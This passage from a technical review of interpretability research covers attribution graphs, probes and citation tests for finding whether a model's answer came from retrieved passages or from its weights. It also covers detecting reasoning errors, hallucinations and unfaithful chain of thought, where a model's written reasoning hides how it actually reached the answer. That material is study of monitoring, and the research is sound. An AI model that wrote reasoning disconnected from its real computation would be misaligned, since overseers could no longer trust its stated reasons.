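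Another approach, *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), uses a single run to split each token's probability among seven sources, including the retrieved passage, the user's question and the feedforward layers. It reads the probability before and after each component with the logit lens, and counts the change as that component's contribution. The shares add up exactly to the final probability, but they depend on the order of the components. In the "Paris" example, the first path to write raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73 and gets a share of 0.61. The second raises it from 0.73 to 0.98 and gets 0.25, although both add 3 to the logit. Lu and colleagues used these shares to detect unsupported answers, which does not require the shares to identify the true source.

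Attribution graphs avoid this problem because they measure contributions to logits, which add up to the same total in any order. In principle, a graph could therefore show that the passage added 3 in both columns. The graph would have no node for memory, so the memory path would start at a word such as "France".

### Scoring passages the model already knows

Trinh and colleagues tested what happens to four context-attribution methods when a model learns the contents of the passages they are scoring. These methods give each passage a score for its influence on the response:

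- ContextCite is the random-deletion method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues.
- AttriBoT approximates the effect of deleting each passage separately.
- TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts that score highest. Its score takes into account both what a part achieves alone and what its removal costs.
- TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the words of the response with those for the words of the context.

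To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned them on cybersecurity texts. Without any passages in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before this training and 76.6% after it. Qwen3-8B improved from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The WMDP-Cyber++ benchmark has 1,987 of these questions. Each comes with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection the researchers held back. GPT-4o chose the passages for relevance and joined them into one document, with markers to tell them apart.

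Trinh and colleagues first measured sufficiency and necessity on the original models. If $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy, the two scores for a method's top-ranked passages are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

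On Qwen3-32B, giving the model only the passage that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the benefit of the full document. Removing that passage from the full document reduced that benefit by only 7%. Other passages must have contained much of the same information, so answers can be overdetermined even within the prompt.

The researchers then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score roughly 0.3 on average, so the lowest scores were only slightly above chance.

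Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the passages consistently, because a passage that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its contents. This is reasonable for measuring contribution, but a deletion score measures what the model would lose without the passage. As the "Paris" example shows, that score should fall when the model learns the fact. The scores of the three methods that rely on the response's probability did fall after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, presumably because it uses internal vectors instead.

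In the last test, Trinh and colleagues checked whether the scores could separate passages the model had learned from those it had not. They turned each method's scores into labels by assuming that if removing a relevant passage barely matters, the model has probably learned its contents. There were equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. No method did meaningfully better, and the highest accuracy was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

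This is good evidence that we cannot use these scores to identify stored knowledge, but weaker evidence that the methods fail to find the source of an answer. The labels show whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model used it. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. If the model answered a question entirely from its weights, all six passages would be equally unused, and even a perfect account of what caused the answer would not distinguish the three passages in the fine-tuning data from the three held back. A held-back passage might also contain a fact that the model had learned from another text.

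### Training a probe on one source at a time

*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* counts every statement that follows from the supplied facts as contextual, whether or not the model already knew it. By this definition, about two-thirds of the statements were contextual when nine models received 30 or more facts about a topic. But on the five topics checked for overlap, responses written with no facts supplied closely resembled those facts, so the models could have recalled some of the statements counted as contextual.

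Brink and colleagues instead built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source can supply each answer. They left a name in its Wikipedia passage only if the model did not already know it. In those passages they deleted a different name, so that a gap in the text would not reveal the source. GPT-4o mini then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The [description] is called". The dataset has between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

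They recorded the residual stream at every layer as the model wrote its answer and trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the source. Their main probe takes a weighted average of the layers and applies a linear rule:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell \qquad p(\text{weights}) = \sigma\left(w^{\top}\bar{h} + b\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ along with $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and test data.

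The table gives the ranges of macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two sources, across the three models.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Text of the passage only | 0.65–0.67 |
| Linear probe, final layer, first token of the response | 0.84 |
| Linear probe, all layers, first token of the response | 0.91–0.92 |
| Linear probe, all layers, last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small neural network, all layers, last token of the name | 0.95–0.96 |

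The text-only classifiers did better than guessing because passages about well-known names use somewhat different words from passages about obscure ones. The probes' much higher scores must come from something else.

The linear probe also worked on other datasets without retraining. On SQuAD questions, which the models could answer only from a passage, it identified the source correctly 92–99.6% of the time. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it was right 95.5–99.6% of the time. On ParaRel prompts, where a false statement contradicts what the model learned in training, its macro-F1 was 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. It did poorly on questions about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers.

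Brink and colleagues also looked at whether using the wrong source leads to mistakes. When a question required memory and the passage was irrelevant, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe indicated that the model had relied on the passage. When a question required the passage, the error rate was about 30% higher if the probe indicated that the model had relied on memory. These increases are relative, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate of 20% to 34%. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the correct source.

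### A source the model used or one it merely had

In AttriWiki, the source that was available is always the source the model used, so the probe could have learned to detect availability. It may, for example, detect whether the name the model is writing also appears in the prompt. The text-only classifiers do not rule this out because they never saw the answer. A plain text search for the name would sort most AttriWiki examples correctly, and it would also work on SQuAD, WebQuestions and ParaRel.

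In one of three checks, Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it does more than detect whether a passage is present.

Another check placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72%, and the small neural network's fell to 54%, close to guessing. Both probes are clearly affected by whether the answer appears in the prompt, although the linear one also picks up something else. The labels are a little uncertain here too, since the unrelated passage could have helped the model produce the answer.

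The most relevant check used questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probe is not just detecting whether the weights contain the fact. They also take the result to show that models prefer the passage, but this assumes that the probe's attributions are correct for these answers. A probe that mostly detected whether the answer was in the prompt would give a similar result, and there are no independent labels to check the attributions against.

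Models' reports about their own answers show a similar result. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked them whether their answer came from the document or from their knowledge. When the document stated a true fact that the model already knew, the model almost always named the document as the source.

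To find out what these reports depend on, the researchers edited the model's cache after it had answered but before they asked about the source. The cache stores the vectors through which later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report, but it changed every time they copied in the cached vectors for the question and answer from another run, in which the same words had followed a different document. A model that had answered "Paris" after reading about snow would then credit the document, even though its document still didn't mention Paris.

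The report therefore depends on a trace that the model forms while answering, which could record either the source it used or the sources it had. One experiment suggests that this trace also affects which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors cached after a supporting document and those cached after an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered questions whose document contradicted its knowledge. This switched the answer to the other source in 51–85% of cases, contrary to the instructions the model was given. Random changes of the same size usually switched few answers, though in one setting they switched 24%.

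But supporting and irrelevant documents differ both in what information is available and in what the model uses. The intervention could have worked by making the document seem more or less relevant. Afendulev and colleagues leave both interpretations open, and the same uncertainty applies to the AttriWiki probe.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal vectors with and without a passage to detect whether the model had trained on it. Their average AUROC across nine models was 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the best methods based on the probability of the text. They stress that this does not identify the source of any particular answer, because a model can have trained on a passage and still read the answer from the prompt.

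Even the training labels are questionable. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as training data and text from after February 2018 as new to the models. But the models came out in 2024, so they may have trained on much of the later text too. If so, the method might partly be detecting differences between older and newer articles.

### Citations to passages the answer did not depend on

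Many retrieval systems ask the model to cite its passages, which suggests to readers that the cited passage produced the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how often this is false. They began with answers containing a value, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the value with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the claim as contextual if the model gave the false value and as parametric if it repeated the original. They usually discarded cases where it gave neither or both.

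The share of parametric claims ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family it generally rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of parametric claims included a citation, about the same share as for contextual claims. For example, when asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952.

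These rates depend on details of the method. The researchers first edited only the body of each passage, which left the true year visible in some titles. A model could then read the year from the title and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depended on how far the false year was from the true one. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the gap was two to five years and 16.3% when it was more than a century. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible date.

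In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the edited, false value but also included the true one and a comment that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as contextual, although the model was clearly using both the prompt and its weights.

Like other conflict experiments, the substitution shows only which source has the stronger effect when the two support different answers. Suppose the passage adds 3.1 to the logit of "Paris" and memory adds 2.9. If we edit the passage to name Madrid, "Madrid" gets 3.1 and "Paris" gets 2.9, so the model answers "Madrid". By this test, we would class the original answer as contextual, although memory supplied nearly half of its logit.

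Abbas and colleagues then looked for ways to detect parametric claims without editing the passages. Checking whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance, and the reason seems to be that the automated checker missed plain contradictions between dates. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That may happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the edits had removed the original value from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 parametric claims cited a passage that contained the claimed value.

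Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages worked better. The table shows how well several measures separated parametric from contextual claims.

| Measure | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Change in uncertainty at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.70–0.88 |
| Largest effect of deleting one passage | 0.54–0.67 |
| Support for the claim in the passages | 0.45–0.55 |

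ContextCite, which the researchers ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The probability of the disputed value with the passages present also performed close to chance on five of the six models. Once a passage states a value, the model gives that value a high probability whether or not its weights already stored it.

The best measure works mainly by detecting whether the model can produce the original value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 claims. Of these, 29 were parametric, and for the other 191 the model followed the edited passage anyway. The AUROC fell to 0.65 among these claims, so the measure is least reliable for answers that could have come from either source. Overall, it was not accurate enough for flagging citations, because even at its best, fewer than half of the claims it flagged were parametric.

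Abbas and colleagues did not test methods that read a model's internal vectors. Their claims would be a hard test for the AttriWiki probe because the disputed value always appears in a passage in the original prompts, so a probe that only detected whether the answer was in the prompt would do no better than chance.

### How to test an attribution graph against known sources

No published study appears to have scored attribution graphs against answers whose sources are known. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) probably came closest in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, where they used transcoders to build graphs for answers based on retrieved passages. But they sorted the graphs by whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer can come from either the prompt or the weights.

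The existing datasets would allow a direct test. Fine-tuning, as in the WMDP-Cyber++ experiments, can control whether the weights contain a fact, and deleting the answer from a passage, as in AttriWiki, controls whether the prompt does. Together they give four versions of each question:

| | Fact not in the weights | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage omits the answer** | No source | Weights only |
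| **Passage states the answer** | Prompt only | Both |

Researchers would build a graph for each version and add up the contributions that favour the answer over its closest rival. They would keep separate totals for paths that start at words stating the answer and paths that start at words cueing it, such as the name of the country. When only one source is available, the larger total should correspond to that source. The graphs would also have to outperform a simple text search, so the test should include passages that mention the answer in an unrelated sentence.

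AttriWiki depends on what each model learned in training, so researchers would need a new version for any model with suitable transcoders. Making one should not be a serious obstacle, since Brink and colleagues added Qwen2.5-7B for $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees and about ten hours on one GPU. Fine-tuning is a bigger complication, because transcoders trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well. Researchers would have to check that the error nodes had not grown, or train new transcoders.

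When an answer is in both the prompt and the weights, there is no single correct label for its source, but researchers can still test the graph by blocking one source and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 6 and "Lyon" has 2. If the graph attributes 3 of Paris's 6 to the passage and 3 to memory, blocking the passage's contribution should lower the log-probability of "Paris" by about 0.30. If it attributes 5 to the passage and 1 to memory, the drop should be about 1.30.

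To remove the prompt's contribution, researchers should leave the prompt intact and stop the attention heads from reading the answer at its position in the passage. Deleting the whole passage would work less well because the model may rely more on memory when it has no context, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Later layers could still compensate for the block, so researchers should also measure whether the memory path grew stronger after it. If it did not, a wrong prediction from the graph would be good evidence that the graph had misjudged how much each source contributed.

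## Judging whether an output is correct from the shape of its graph

Checking whether an output is correct is easier than finding where it came from, so researchers have mostly scored attribution graphs against correctness. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues measured the graphs of a model's reasoning steps and trained a classifier to predict which steps were wrong. They expected failed computations to leave a recognisable pattern that a classifier could detect without anyone interpreting the features.

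### A graph for each reasoning step

The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, writing a chain of thought (the intermediate steps before a final answer). The method works as follows:

1. Replace each feedforward layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active at each token.
2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step, and prune it.
3. Measure the graph. Some measurements are overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others describe the nodes, such as their average activation and influence. The rest describe the connections, such as the share of possible edges that exist and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.
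4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees on these measurements.

The model evaluated Boolean expressions (combinations of "True" and "False") and arithmetic expressions, and solved school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger Llama model judged each step, and for the two artificial tasks the researchers kept only the steps where a program agreed with that judgment. They also discarded everything after the first error, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

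The ten baselines compared with the classifier used the model's output probabilities, the changes in its internal vectors from layer to layer, or probes trained on those vectors.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that were wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
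| Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The graph classifier was clearly better than the baselines, but errors are so rare that it would still raise mostly false alarms. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would contain an error. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool, not a practical checker, partly because building a graph for every step takes so much computation.

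The shape of the graph may also matter less than the idea suggests. On the arithmetic task, removing the connection measurements lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.88. The groups of measurements probably overlap, so this test may understate the importance of each. None of the baselines used transcoder activations without a graph, so it is hard to know how much the graph itself adds.

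A graph built at the last token of a step explains what the model predicts next, not how it produced a wrong number earlier in the step, so the classifier might be detecting the effect of an error the model has already written. When Zhao and colleagues built the graphs at the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC fell to 0.86 for arithmetic and 0.69 for Boolean expressions but stayed at 0.70 for GSM8K. Much of the signal is evidently present before the model makes the mistake.

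### Transfer between tasks

Classifiers trained on one task mostly did not work on the others, which suggests that wrong computations do not have a common shape. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test task.

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
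| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The classifier transferred somewhat between the two artificial tasks, but little to or from word problems. On arithmetic and GSM8K, training on all three tasks worked about as well as specialised training, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error. But using it on a new kind of task would probably require labelled errors from that task.

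When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay within the area covered by correct ones, but some correct steps lay in an area with no wrong ones. A graph's measurements might therefore be better for identifying correct steps than wrong ones.

### Correcting two errors

The researchers also used the graphs to correct two arithmetic mistakes. For the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7 to 14. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the mistake to a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. After they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

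For (-(5+(4\*9))), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the classifier's most important measurements suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. Amplifying a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 and give the correct answer, −41.

These corrections are good evidence that the features affect which operation the model chooses. They are weaker evidence that the shape of a graph reveals errors, because the researchers changed one feature whose meaning they had worked out. A multiplication feature was too active in one case and not active enough in the other, so we need to know what the expression requires to tell whether its activation indicates an error. Two examples also can't show how often such corrections would succeed.

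### Hallucinations about images

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. The study used 150 of the model's answers to questions from *HaloQuest*, a dataset designed to provoke hallucinations (Wang, Bingham et al., 2024). OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled 50 of the answers correct and 100 hallucinated.

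They measured five properties of each answer's graph. Path depth is the average number of nodes on a path, layer span is the number of layers a path crosses, and token distance is how far apart in the text its two ends are. Contribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. It is higher when activation is spread over more features. The last measure is the share of the single most active feature.

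| Average | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Path depth | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layer span | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token distance | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Contribution entropy | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the most active feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant, and all of them were small. Token distance was about 7% lower for hallucinated answers, and entropy about 1% lower. Damianos and colleagues suggest that hallucinations involve more local connections and more concentrated activity. The differences might also come from the length of the answers or the kinds of question in each group.

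A simple classifier using all five measures had an AUROC of 0.68. The paper's margin of ±0.02 describes how much the result varied in cross-validation. The uncertainty from having only 150 answers is larger, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.59 to 0.77. The results therefore suggest that some signal exists, but the sample is too small to establish how strong it is or which measure matters most. Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not claim that the classifier can compete with detectors that read the output.

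Studies of other kinds of graph have reached similarly cautious conclusions. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) linked neurons whose activity was correlated. It used the graphs to predict hallucinations better than simple text-based classifiers, but it too presents them as informative, not as a competitive detector. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) looked for bottlenecks in graphs of attention weights and found that the signs of hallucination differed across three model families.

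### Comparing written reasoning with a circuit

A chain of thought can lead to the right answer without describing how the model reached it. The model might compute an answer early and then write steps that justify it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a method for detecting such "unfaithful" reasoning.

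CIE-Scorer makes two graphs of the same chain of thought, each with one node per sentence. For the internal graph, it picks a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds an attribution graph around these tokens and uses a neural network to compress it into a vector. For the external graph, it averages the model's own layer-15 vectors over the sentence. In both graphs, edges connect each sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors. The score is the distance between the two graphs:

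$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[ \alpha \left(A_{ij} - A'_{kl}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha) \left\| x_i - x'_k \right\|^2 \right] \pi_{ik}\, \pi_{jl}$$

Here $x$ stands for the sentence vectors and $A$ for the edge weights of the external graph, and $x'$ and $A'$ are their counterparts in the internal graph. The matrix $\pi$ matches sentences between the two graphs, and $\alpha$ sets how much the edges count relative to the vectors. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

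The table compares CIE-Scorer with the classifier from Zhao and colleagues and with a language model that judged the written text. Each cell gives accuracy and F1 in percent.

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Graph-shape classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 / 60.8 | Out of memory | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
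| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0 / 79.7 | Out of memory | 70.2 / 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer did best throughout, though its lead in F1 over the judge was sometimes small. It also transferred between some subjects. It did as well on LogicQA when trained on biomedical questions as when trained on LogicQA. It transferred much less well to or from algebra.

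The labels behind these scores come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can directly observe a model's internal reasoning, so two experts read each chain of thought and looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. CIE-Scorer then learned to assign larger distances to the chains that the experts had labelled unfaithful. Its accuracy therefore shows that it can predict human judgements of the text, but not that it can detect a real gap between the text and the model's computation. The benchmark is also small, with 1,183 labelled chains across four models and four datasets, or about 74 per combination.

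The benchmark shows that correctness is a poor substitute for faithfulness. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers (23%) and faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong answers (48%).

### Correctness, support and source

Correctness also differs from support (whether the prompt states or implies the answer) and from source. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), all 14 models tested could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they used no tool, but several answered "Albert II" after seeing corrupted search results. The table extends this example to other passages and answers.

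| Passage in the prompt | Answer | Correct? | Supported by the prompt? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Laika | Yes | No | Weights |
| Names Laika | Laika | Yes | Yes | Passage, weights or both |
| Names Albert II | Laika | Yes | No | Weights |
| Names Albert II | Albert II | No | Yes | Probably the passage |
| None | Albert II | No | No | Weights, as a false memory or a guess |

A correct answer can come from the passages a model is given or from what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with accurate ones, so it must have known many of the facts that the passages supplied.

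Wrong answers can also match a genuine document. *GT-FENG* (2026) asked 11 models about amounts in tax law, where the applicable version of an article may not be the current one. When the system retrieved current versions, 72.8% of the wrong answers were amounts in the retrieved text. A detector of unsupported answers, such as one based on attention and feedforward scores, could reasonably accept these answers because the prompt contains the figures. However, a model might have remembered the current amount from training, so the source is uncertain.

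A model's citations don't establish where its answer came from either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, and added them to other documents without any factual context. When they added a phrase to a relevant document that the model had not cited before, the model cited it for that phrase in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for random documents. The model often seems to cite documents because their words match its answers, though this doesn't prove that those answers came from memory.

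A classifier can confuse an answer's source with its correctness because the two often go together in its training data. Suppose that half of a model's answers come from passages and are correct 80% of the time, while the other half come from memory and are correct 40% of the time. A classifier that detected the source perfectly, and nothing else, would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, about as good as the graph classifier's result on GSM8K. If only 20% of the answers from passages were correct, the same classifier's AUROC would fall to 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

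If answers from passages and from memory were equally accurate, even a perfect error detector could not tell us which source an answer came from. The arithmetic task is roughly like this, because right and wrong steps both use numbers from the prompt and rules of arithmetic from the weights. The AUROC of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that graphs can identify a source.

The *HaloQuest* labels put hallucinations from several sources in one category. Some questions contain a false premise, some require careful inspection of the image, and some ask for information that the image does not show. A hallucinated answer might therefore repeat a false claim from the question, reflect a misreading of the image, or be a guess based on the model's weights.

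Measurements of shape also leave out which words or image regions the paths start from, which is the information that would help most. The invented graphs for Michael Jordan and for Priya, whose prompt states her sport, had the same influence scores and differed only in their starting words.

Another experiment by Damianos and colleagues did track where paths start. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photographs. The graphs had very few connections between the image and the answer, and removing the parts of the image with the highest attribution scores barely changed the answer's probability. This is encouraging, but the photographs could not have supplied the answer. A map of France with Paris marked would be a harder test, because the model could then read the answer from the image or recall it.

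## How the graphs compare and how far they describe the model

Researchers have used four main kinds of graph to study how information reaches a model's output.

| | Flow graph | Attribution graph | Attribution graph with QK attributions | Component circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | SAE features at each layer | Prompt tokens, active transcoder features, errors, candidate outputs | Prompt tokens, active SAE features, errors, candidate outputs | Whole attention heads and feedforward layers |
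| Edges | Similarity between features' decoder vectors | Direct effect of one node on another | Direct effects split by attention head, plus the feature pairs behind each head's attention scores | Effect of one component on another or on the output, usually found by swapping activations between runs |
| Specific to one prompt? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually covers many prompts for one task |
| Explains attention? | No | No | Partly | Partly: it can show which earlier heads change where a head attends |
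| Evidence about source | The layer where a feature may first appear | The words where paths start and the features in between | Also why the model read from those words | The components a model needs when only one source has the answer |

A flow graph is the same for every prompt, and a component circuit usually describes an average over many prompts, so neither helps much in explaining a single answer. Attribution graphs cover single answers, but those built from transcoders describe a local replacement model. How well they describe the original model depends on how much of its computation the features cover and on mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement computes its outputs in the same way as the original.

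### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage with two scores, each between 0 and 1. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that comes from tokens and features, averaged across nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

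Let $A_{vr}$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from error node $r$, let $B$ be the matrix of influence along all paths, and let $w_v$ be the influence of $v$ on the output $t$. The scores are then

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{te} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v \left(1 - \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{errors}} A_{vr}\right)}{\sum_v w_v}$$

In the invented graph for Michael Jordan, 0.45 of the influence on "basketball" started at "Jordan", 0.30 at "sport" and 0.25 at error nodes, so the replacement score is 0.75. The output took 0.8 of its direct input from features, the basketball feature took 0.9 of its input from a token, and the "say a sport" feature took all of its input from one. If the output itself has a weight of 1, completeness is

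$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} \approx 0.86$$

Replacement is the stricter score because errors compound along a path. If every node takes 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 however long the paths are, but the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report almost equal completeness scores for the CLT graph (0.80) and the graph from ordinary transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This is probably because paths in CLT graphs are shorter, so there are fewer places for errors to enter.

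Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November. They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and found that the middle layers were much harder to reconstruct than the rest. A CLT that activates the same number of features in every layer therefore wastes some of them. Their version ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, so harder layers can have more. They compared it with three alternatives on the same 100 prompts.

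| How the CLT selects features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (a threshold for each feature) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

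The new method did best on both scores, but about 38% of the influence in its graphs still started at error nodes. We can't compare its 0.617 directly with Anthropic's 0.61, because the models and prompts differ.

The JumpReLU row shows a weakness of the replacement score. The JumpReLU CLT reconstructed the model worst but still had the second-best score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features, since these give influence more paths to follow. A graph scores higher when more of its influence passes through features, whether or not the original model works that way.

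Zhuo and colleagues excluded any prompt in which the next token had already appeared, to avoid predictions that were too easy. This is sensible for comparing CLTs, but it removes the cases in which a model copies a word from its context. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how complete a graph would be for an answer that came from a supplied document.

### Where a trace stops

An error node has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with random capitals and misplaced letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the features related to refusal. Text like this is rare in a CLT's training data, so the CLT probably reconstructs it badly.

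Less extreme errors can also leave the source of an answer uncertain. Suppose a passage states an answer that the model also knows. The words stating the answer have 0.36 of the influence, the words that cue the model to recall it have 0.25, and error nodes have the other 0.39. The error nodes may hold information copied from the passage, a recalled fact, or something unrelated. Tracing them could put the passage's share anywhere from 0.36 to 0.75 and the cues' share anywhere from 0.25 to 0.64, so either could be the larger source.

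Pruning makes graphs easier to read, but it also widens the gap. Ameisen and colleagues recalculated completeness for the abbreviation of "The International Advanced Security Group", counting every discarded node as an error. The graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and the one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

### The same output by a different mechanism

Error terms make a local replacement model match the original model on the prompt it was built for, even if its features are random, so the match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Features that accurately reconstruct the feedforward outputs are better evidence, but the results are mixed. The largest CLT for 18L had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, relative to the size of those outputs, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. Without error terms,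 the replacement model for 18L chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases.

Even perfect reconstruction would not settle the matter. A note on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, explains why with a layer that computes the absolute value of a number. Two neurons are enough:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

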